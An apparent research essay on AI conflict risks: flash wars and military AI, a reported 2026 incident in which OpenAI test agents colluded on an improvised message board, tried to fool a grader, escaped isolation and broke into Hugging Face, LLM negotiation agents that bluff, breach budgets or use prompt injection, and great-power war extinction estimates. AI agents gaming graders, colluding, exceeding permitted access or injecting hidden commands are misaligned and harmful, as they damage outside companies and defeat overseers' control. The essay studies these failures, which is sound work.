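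Two navies might program their patrol drones to answer any attack with a slightly stronger one. If one drone misread a collision as an attack, the fighting could escalate to missile strikes before an officer on either side understood what was happening. In the 2010 flash crash, a futures exchange could pause all E-mini trading at once. Nobody can pause two navies that way, and a navy that pauses alone may lose its ships.

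A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that a different fear, that AI will launch nuclear weapons, distracts people from more realistic dangers. It argues that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are even less willing to delegate than elected politicians. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control. Militaries also have little use for AI in this role. They need it to find targets that move and hide, whereas nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance. The commentary cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

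The commentary is more worried that AI will make people likelier to start a war, in three ways:

- Arms racing: China deters the United States with about 16% as many nuclear warheads, but leaders seem to think that falling behind in AI would mean losing everything, perhaps permanently. Each advance by a rival then looks like a catastrophe.
- Miscalculation: inspectors can count ships and missiles, but nobody can easily tell how well a rival's AI will perform in battle. Faked images and overconfidence in new weapons add to the confusion.
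- Speed: leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and decide what to do. Hypersonic weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around defences could leave them less than ten.

### Military use of AI in 2026

The commentary's main evidence is the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. US and Israeli forces used AI to analyse their own forces and potential targets, and to divide the targets among thousands of strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to help track and target tankers and US helicopters. The war became a contest between hidden Iranian launchers and the drones hunting them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war" repeated over several months.

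AI Frontiers found no link between AI and the decision to go to war, and it does not describe automated systems escalating the fighting against anyone's wishes. It is a single commentary on a recent war, and it does not separate language models from other kinds of AI. It does show that militaries already use AI to choose targets at high speed, which is closer to the conditions for a flash war than to those for a machine-ordered nuclear launch.

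Militaries have so far used language models mainly as advisers and analysts. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he says models already shape human strategists' discussions and expects them to do so more as they improve.

### How an adviser could still matter

The objection therefore applies more to the headlines about Payne's experiment than to Payne. AI Frontiers adds that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That is probably true of a president, but less clearly true of the officers and analysts who decide what the president hears. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect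 automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed problems that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Conventional war could also change nuclear policy even if AI had no role in controlling nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose a fast war before it has time to think may adopt a policy of launching as soon as it receives a warning, or authorise local commanders to launch without further orders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond. Perimeter did not use AI, and historians dispute how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but it still makes AI Frontiers' confidence about every future government seem too strong. According to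 the article on strategic stability, the temptation will probably be greatest for states that doubt their forces could survive a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

The same article gives reasons to expect less danger. Militaries want weapons that work and that they control. Better software might detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time. If so, officers who distrusted it too much would also be a risk. The author thinks there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

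Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely, but warns that they may come to rely on models for their judgments. If rival governments all did this, their models could trade dozens of moves a day while the leaders struggled to keep up. He tried such contests with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and found, on evidence he calls anecdotal, that even models aware of the risk could drift towards conflict.

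### Which research this case supports

AI Frontiers prefers to discuss dangers that this field already studies as causes of conflict. Uncertainty about a rival's AI is a problem of private information, and the fear of falling permanently behind is the commitment problem of a declining power that faces a rising rival. Accepting the objection would therefore shift research from machines that launch missiles to governments that use AI while bargaining with each other.

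The most helpful experiment would give military officers a simulated crisis, provide only some of them with a model's advice, and measure whether the advice made their decisions more aggressive. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran this experiment. Researchers should repeat each crisis many times, with and without a deadline, and test the complete system that a military plans to use. Jensen and colleagues also call for studies of people working with models, and for expert answers to compare with the models' answers.

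Work on accidents also has good support. States need ways to show that an automated attack was unintended, and ways to pause together. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Technical researchers could design records that a rival would trust and that do not reveal how the weapons work.

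There is much less support here for surrogate goals, or for programs that bargain by reading each other's source code, because people would still set the terms on both sides. Training models to be more restrained is also not enough, because a general staff that saw a restrained model lose would choose a different adviser. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models and lost to both of the others, partly because they had learned that they could safely escalate against it.

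## AI agents that acted together without permission in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Each agent was a running copy of a model that worked on a task with software tools. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running a test on the agents and had meant to keep each of them cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

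OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their account. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records and expect that some errors remain.

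### From a request for help to a break-in

In the ExploitGym test, each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

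On 8 July one of these agents noticed that others were using the same internal software service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They thought they couldn't use this method, because they expected a grader to read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting their answers.

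The agents organised this work themselves. One agent with a large budget of computing time took over from the agent that had started the board and, while active, handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments or adopted rules that let one agent pause or veto another's plan.

This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's systems. After another agent confirmed the flaw, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it malicious and refused to join. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none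 in which an agent tried to.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were looking more for information about how the test was graded than for answers to it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the grader and 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and the solutions or records were for about 30%. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation.

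These figures are rough, because an AI model inferred the motives from the agents' reasoning and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. The two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal how the grader worked. But the difference helps to explain why the agents cooperated, because a way to fool the grader would have helped every agent on the board, while the solution to one task was useful only to agents with that task.

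### Who was harmed and how OpenAI responded

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the attackers stole no critical data. The incident still took the company's security team two weeks of full-time work, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*. The agents also misused accounts or programs belonging to customers of two other companies.

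OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another improvised board, but on-call staff advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it offline. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the new board appeared.

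Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face and stopped the test. It disclosed its role publicly the next day, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. In November it agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, deep access to its models and internal systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

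### Other groups of agents

OpenAI's agents found each other on other occasions too. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki run by volunteers. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used the wiki to share answers to web-research tasks and ways around their restrictions. The four investigators think these agents were probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Reuters then reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other sites in this way, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

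California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has tested these claims, and the total does not show how many cases involved groups of agents. In one of the cases, on 20 September, a single agent allegedly escaped its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours.

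### A group failure or one failure copied many times

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of the same research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The attack may therefore have been a copied individual failure, in which OpenAI ran one faulty model many times and each agent would have done much the same harm alone. In a group failure, the harm depends on the agents interacting. Better training could fix a copied failure, but a group failure may also require changes to how agents communicate.

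Suppose a break-in requires a password and a software flaw, and each agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one finds both is about 0.1%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group has both is about 49%, and then all 1,200 can use them. But if a password alone were enough, the chance that at least one isolated agent broke in would be 70%. Running many copies of an agent can therefore be dangerous even if they don't cooperate, though cooperation matters much more when an attack takes several discoveries.

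There is good evidence that the agents, as copies of one model, shared a fault. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During one of the training runs used to produce it, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and some were rewarded for doing so. In May, before the message board existed, an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task tried on its own to break through to the internet. Impossible tasks also seem to have led many copies to act the same way. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

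The attack itself is harder to attribute to agents working alone. The agent that found the credentials was looking for them because another agent had asked the board for them, and a third agent was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds joined only after others had shown that the attack worked. One of them reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." However, the agent that found the credentials also found the first flaw, which suggests that one capable agent might have got in unaided.

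Agents also ran experiments that made no sense for an agent working alone. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from what happened to them, including how the grading worked after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even one long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. They add that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents, since they never found a general way to fool the grader.

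The agents' willingness to cheat therefore looks like a copied fault, while the scale of the attack probably depended on their acting as a group. The two are hard to separate cleanly because the copied traits included a readiness to cooperate. OpenAI found that its agents had learned during training to improvise ways of communicating, even when they had no collaboration tool. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the training run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

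Experiments could separate the two explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Change to the test | Likely result if the failure was copied | Likely result if the group caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully isolate every agent | Agents attack outside systems about as often | Attacks become much rarer |
| Give one agent the combined computing budget of many | It gets about as far as the group did | It gets stuck earlier |
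| Plant messages on the board that urge restraint | Little changes | Fewer agents join |
| Mix in models from other developers | Mostly copies of the faulty model attack | Other models join after reading the board |

The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol does not settle the last of these comparisons, because both models came from the same company and Sol's 5% share of the attackers depends partly on how many Sol agents were running. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, but researchers could run similar experiments on other models, much as Bichler and colleagues did with pricing agents.

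A comparison using OpenAI's existing records would take fewer resources. Tens of thousands of agents took the test and only about 1,200 used the board, so investigators could check how many of the others tried to attack an outside system alone. They would have to compare agents with the same task and a similar budget, since those with impossible tasks and more time were more likely to find the board. Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had used the board. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the scope of their investigation, although METR had earlier proposed that such investigations cover it, as The Decoder reported.

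### Closer to collusion than to conflict

Collusion fits this case best of the three failure modes in the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. OpenAI wanted its agents to work independently, which is not quite the same as competing, but the failure was of the same kind because the agents cooperated too well and harmed outsiders, as petrol stations harm drivers when they agree to keep prices high.

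The agents mostly wanted the same thing but had some trouble coordinating. They overwrote each other's work, and one gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After a case of impersonation, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. People had no reason to want the agents to solve these coordination problems.

People can care about this case without fearing extinction. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), but his company still had to clean up after the agents. A break-in at an uninvolved company is a common-sense reason to study groups of agents. It also shows that cooperation among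 language-model agents can do real damage outside a simulated market.

Stronger isolation or a quicker response to the June alert might also have prevented the damage, without any research on groups. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests, the automatic reviewer it uses in some of its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked. That reviewer evaluates one agent's actions at a time, so it doesn't need a theory of groups.

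But an AI reviewer could itself collude with the agents it reviews. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule out that it had misled them, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Researchers could test whether a model reports misconduct less reliably when the offender is a copy of itself, or after it has read other agents' requests for help.

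The incident gives much less support to research on bargaining and threats. Agents mostly shared information freely, and the investigators found only a few explicit trades. The closest case to a commitment problem involved an agent that had promised to risk its own run and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds", and it apparently agreed. Better ways to make promises binding would have helped the group hold such volunteers to their word, and so cheat more effectively.

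## AI agents that bargain on behalf of people

An agent buying for one person and an agent selling for another want different prices, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which mostly wanted the same thing. Companies have begun to delegate such negotiations to software. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar products. Negotiations in which both sides use agents are the closest existing case to the bargaining that AI conflict researchers study, because the agents can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both owners.

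### A sale that both sides lose

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as 80. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and their gains always add up to 20. But if the buyer's agent refuses to go above 85 and the seller's agent refuses to go below 95, there is no sale and the gain of 20 is lost.

People may still have reason to use firm agents. Suppose flexible agents agree on 90 with each other but give way to a firm opponent. The gains are then:

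| | Flexible seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible buyer | 10 each | Buyer 5, seller 15 |
| Firm buyer | Buyer 15, seller 5 | Nothing for either |

This is the game of Chicken again, and here firm agents earn more than others as long as fewer than half of opponents are firm. If people use the same kind of agent to buy and to sell, and keep switching to whichever kind earns more, about half the agents will end up firm and a quarter of all worthwhile sales will fail.

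Sometimes a negotiation should end without a deal. If the buyer will pay at most 70 and the seller won't accept that little, both agents should walk away. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, distinguishes these cases from ones where a deal is possible. Cases with no possible deal are hardest to recognise when the buyer's and seller's limits almost meet and the other side keeps up the pressure.

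### How often agents fail to agree

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy or a job offer. About 32% of the chair negotiations and 31% of the others ended without a deal. Some of those failures may have been justified, and some entrants were not trying to win. One told their agent to be the worst negotiator possible. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

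Agents instructed to be friendlier made more deals. Under the researchers' statistical model, the deal rate for the chair rises from about 55% with the coldest instructions to 73% with the warmest. In the tenancy and job negotiations, the warmest agents earned about 3% less per deal than the coldest but about a fifth more overall, because they made more deals. Instructions to be dominant had no clear effect on the deal rate.

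Newer models rarely miss simple deals. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 320 negotiations for each of five models. The buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, so every failure to agree was a missed deal. The models agreed in 97.5–100% of negotiations under every condition. Liang and Xu found agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller.

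Agreeing on those contracts took about three rounds, when ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. As a stress test, Liang and Xu assumed that each round of delay made the deal less valuable. On that assumption, the delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible gain. Software can exchange offers in seconds, so in practice a few extra rounds will often reduce a deal's value very little.

Other experiments found far more failures. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) tested agents that represented different organisations. Of the 241 baseline runs in which a deal was possible, 102 (42%) ended without one. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents bargained over how to share a road, and 330 of 1,080 negotiations failed. The agents escalated in every failed negotiation but in only 2.7% of the successful ones. Agents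 that cannot agree have more time to escalate, so this doesn't show that escalation caused the failures.

Two negotiations in *Sharing the Road* (2026) resemble the bicycle sale. In one, the agents' claims fell from 110% of what there was to divide to 105%, then to 100%, when they reached a deal. In the other, the agents adjusted their claims for five rounds but never made them compatible.

The failure rate ranges from about 1% to 42%. The experiments used different models, tasks and time limits, and nobody yet knows which of these affects the rate most.

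### When one side has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which unequal Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend, and the agents closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. More than 500 items were on offer, but an unsold item is a missed deal only if somebody wanted it at a price the owner would have accepted.

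Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of this market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The employees didn't notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

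In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices. Using a better model helped more than giving tougher instructions, which would put people who can't afford the better model at a disadvantage.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues found a similar gap. Nine models bought and sold 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, at five budget levels. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, three weaker models paid 1–2% more as buyers than R1 did against itself, and received 7–14% less as sellers. But bargaining harder also led to fewer sales. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed relatively few deals, while GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit.

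A model's capability doesn't determine how much it gains when it bargains with models from other companies. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's most capable Qwen model got only 27% of the gain from trade when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini got 67% when it bought from them.

Specialised software may bargain better than language models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues simulated a freight market and compared nine openly available language models with the two strongest specialised programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Another program, trained only on isolated negotiations, found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market but 16% of the time when customers were scarce. The lower figure was mostly due to the program's failure to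 compete, though two carriers had to go without work because there were nine carriers and only seven customers.

### Bluffs, tricks and broken limits

Agents mislead each other without being told to. In one of the negotiations in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price and claimed it was barely above cost. When only one agent knew both sides' limits, that agent usually made misleading claims but seldom told outright lies. Its bluffs didn't help, since it took only 28–42% of the gain. The uninformed agent opened with an ambitious demand, and the informed one conceded too much.

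Training could make agents both less honest and worse at reaching agreements. Miceli-Barone and his colleagues trained agents to maximize profit, which got them better deals but made them more deceptive. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the pair's total gain fell below that of untrained agents. A pair could lose this gain only by failing to agree, so the training must have caused missed deals.

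Agents can also attack an opponent's software. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the entry that took the most value for itself used prompt injection (commands hidden in ordinary text) to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Another entry told its agent to lie, invent deadlines and make threats, but the agent could threaten nothing worse than walking away.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Some businesses invented awards, spread rumours of food poisoning at competitors or hid commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the dishonest business. The researchers compared markets that each ran on a different model, so they measured how well each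 model shopped but not which would do better if two models bargained with each other.

Weaker models also broke their owners' limits. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.4% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 12% with a small Qwen model. Sellers sold below cost in 0.3–8% of cases. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. In 19.2% of negotiations in Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party, while the most capable never did. Better models should reduce this problem, and so would a simple program that blocks deals outside the owner's limits.

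### Which of these harms are conflict

The missed bicycle sale is conflict in the sense used here, because both people would have preferred a sale at 90. Needless delay is a milder case, since it leaves both sides worse off and both could have avoided it.

An unfair split is not conflict. If the bicycle sells for 98 instead of 90, the seller gains what the buyer loses, so no other price would be better for both. The split may still be seriously unjust, especially if large companies can always afford better agents than their customers. But research on avoiding conflict would not fix that injustice, and might entrench it if agents learned to accept poor terms to avoid conflict.

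Manipulation also usually moves money from one side to the other. A buyer tricked into paying 110 for the bicycle loses 10, and the seller gains 30. However, manipulation can lead to conflict later. It worsens the problem of private information, because agents that have learned to expect tricks may mistake a seller's true limit for a bluff.

### How much harm there is today

The harm from missed deals is probably small so far. A buyer who could get a similar bicycle elsewhere for 92 loses only 2 by missing a deal at 90. Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart's software handles contracts that its staff could not have negotiated one by one, so when a negotiation fails, the supplier may be no worse off than before the software existed. Only one of these experiments, Project Deal, led to an exchange of real goods, and it involved about $4,000.

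The loss could grow with the number of deals. If agents negotiated a million sales like the bicycle sale, missing 1% of them would waste 200,000, and missing 42% would waste 8.4 million. Missed deals also do more harm when the parties have no one else to deal with, as with a factory and the only supplier of an essential part, or two governments in a dispute.

For now, unfair splits and manipulation are probably the larger problems. Someone who cares only about present harm should therefore start with spending limits, security against hidden commands and ways for people to find out whether their agent got a good price. These measures are mostly consumer protection and ordinary software security.

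### Choosing among acceptable agreements

Bargaining agents have to settle on one of many agreements that both sides prefer to none, so this case supports research on how they can do that. The earlier cases do not. The pricing software case supports research on how to disrupt cooperation, and the trading programs of 2010 never made one another an offer.

Accidental factors often determine how present agents divide the gain from a deal. The customer agents in Magentic Marketplace chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, which gave businesses more reason to reply quickly than to offer a better price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents understood what their opponents wanted but made little use of it, and that opening offers largely determined the final terms. Liang and Xu found that the division also varied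 by developer. When models bargained with others from the same company, buyers took on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

Greater skill will not necessarily solve this, because two reasonable ideas of fairness can clash. One agent might insist on 90 for the bicycle because that divides the gain equally, and the other on 95 because similar bicycles sell for that. Both owners would accept either price, but neither agent has a reason to adopt the other's standard. Cosentino and colleagues tried making agents state what they wanted in return for each concession. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

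One remedy is for the agents to agree beforehand on a fallback rule, such as splitting the difference between their final demands. The firm buyer at 85 and the firm seller at 95 would then have traded at 90. But this rule rewards extreme demands, since a buyer who stopped at 81 would pay only 88. Researchers could look for fallback rules that prevent missed deals without encouraging extreme demands, and test them on agents from different developers.

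How urgent this research is depends on whether agents remain so eager to make deals. Liang and Xu cite research by Kirshner and colleagues that found language models more eager than people to reach a deal. Companies that train agents for profit may remove that eagerness, as the joint training in *Used Car Salesbots?* appears to have done. Bargaining agents give much less reason to study threats of serious harm, because an agent that can only refuse to trade has little to threaten with.

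## Great-power war as an extinction-focused reason

A failed bicycle sale costs two people a little money. A failed bargain between two nuclear-armed governments could cost millions of lives or, at worst, end human history. Someone who wants above all to prevent extinction might therefore support AI conflict research as a way to prevent a great-power war, meaning a direct war between states such as the United States, China, Russia and India. How much the research would help depends on four numbers:

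reduction in extinction risk = W × E × A × R

W is the chance of a great-power war this century. E is the chance that such a war would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss. A is the share of that risk due to AI, and R is the share of the AI-related risk that conflict research could remove.

### The chance of war

The world has had about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. If the risk stayed at 2% a year, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years would be about 80%. But at that rate, the world had only a 20% chance of getting through the 80 years since the Second World War without one, so the risk may have fallen. Nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions could each explain a fall. Allowing for this, Stephen Clare, who wrote the profile, calculated a 45% chance of a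 major war by 2100, which implies about 22% by 2050. His overall estimate is higher, about one in three before 2050, and he considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades.

A probability of about one in three also appears elsewhere, but for different events. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* gives it as the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War in the next 100 years. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) gives about a 35% chance of any serious direct conflict before 2100 and only a 10% chance of one deadlier than the Second World War. Clare also wrote the Founders Pledge report, so these estimates are not independent.

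In March 2023, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a third world war before 2050 at 20%, counting only wars that kill more than 10 million people.

### From war to extinction

The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, so a war that killed everyone would have to kill some 30 times that share. A few wars are far deadlier than the rest. Among 95 wars between states since 1816, the median number of battle deaths was 8,000 and the average was 334,000. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, fitted a curve to these data and found that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of 1.5%.

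80,000 Hours considers this too high, because it extends the curve to a war more than 100 times larger than any in the data, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before killing everyone. *How bad could a war get* likewise finds no strong technological reason to extend the curve that far. Adding up rough guesses for each kind of weapon gives 0.025%, a sixtieth of Braumoeller's figure. Clare estimates a 0.025–1% chance of an extinction-level war this century, and a 0.05–2% chance of a war that seriously damages the long-term future in any way.

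Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is near the top of that range. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six and attributed about a tenth of it to great-power war, or about 1.7%. poppinfresh's estimate was 1–2% by 2100, and poppinfresh noted that this closely matched Ord's. The match is weak evidence because Founders Pledge says it calibrated its model against the few earlier estimates.

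Nuclear weapons account for little of the extinction risk from great-power war. In a model by Clare (poppinfresh), over 99% of that risk comes from military technologies that states have yet to develop. He puts the chance that a large nuclear exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter at perhaps 5%, and he doubts that even a war that killed 99.99% of people would usually lead to extinction. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the extinction risk from AI in May 2025 and "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, according to The Sociable. The extinction-focused case therefore rests mostly on future weapons that Clare finds difficult to imagine.

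Such weapons would be dangerous even in peacetime. Clare estimates a 30–70% chance that states would use them in a war and a 5–30% chance that they would use them without one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that states invent them and a 5% chance that using them causes an existential catastrophe. At the midpoints of his ranges, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.25% with a war and 0.5 × 0.175 × 0.05 = 0.44% without one. Preventing the war would then remove about two thirds of the risk.

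### A result that spans four orders of magnitude

The other two factors are harder to estimate, so the table uses guesses for both. poppinfresh calls AI's share of the risk a key question and leaves it open. In the weapon-by-weapon sum from 80,000 Hours, AI is one of five equal contributors, which would make its share a fifth. The share might be much larger, though, because AI could also make war more likely. Nobody appears to have estimated how much of the risk conflict research could remove.

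| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of great-power war this century (W) | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Chance that it causes extinction or permanent collapse (E) | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| Share of that risk due to AI (A) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the AI-related risk that research could remove (R) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Reduction in risk | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

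The first two rows multiply to between 0.05% and 2%, which is Clare's range for serious long-term damage. The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. The four factors are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so the uncertainty is somewhat smaller, but still too large to rank this research against other ways of preventing extinction. R has the widest range, with its highest value 50 times its lowest.

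If every such catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, the low result would be worth about 400 lives on average, the middle one about 110,000 and the high one 4 million. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still think the research worthwhile at the middle or high values, depending on its cost.

### Danger without a war

The formula leaves out the harm that rivalry does while the great powers remain at peace. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Clare therefore calls great-power conflict an existential risk factor, something that raises several other risks to humanity's survival.

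Rivalry raises these risks mainly by making governments less willing to work together on shared dangers and by making them hurry. In 2022, for example, China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan. A government that fears a rival will get a powerful AI system first has reason to skip safety tests, and the system could escape human control even though neither country wanted a war. Founders Pledge finds that most of the long-term risk from great-power conflict comes from lost cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI.

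A later study, Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, identifies seven effects of technological rivalry on catastrophic risk, which fall into three groups: more war, more accidents and wider spread of dangerous technologies. The report leaves open how large some of these effects are and even whether they are harmful. Rivals may build better defences, and governments that try different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. Even so, rivalry probably does more harm than good, which makes the extinction-focused case for reducing it stronger than the table suggests. However, reducing rivalry is mostly a task for diplomats, and AI researchers can help with only part of it.

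### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

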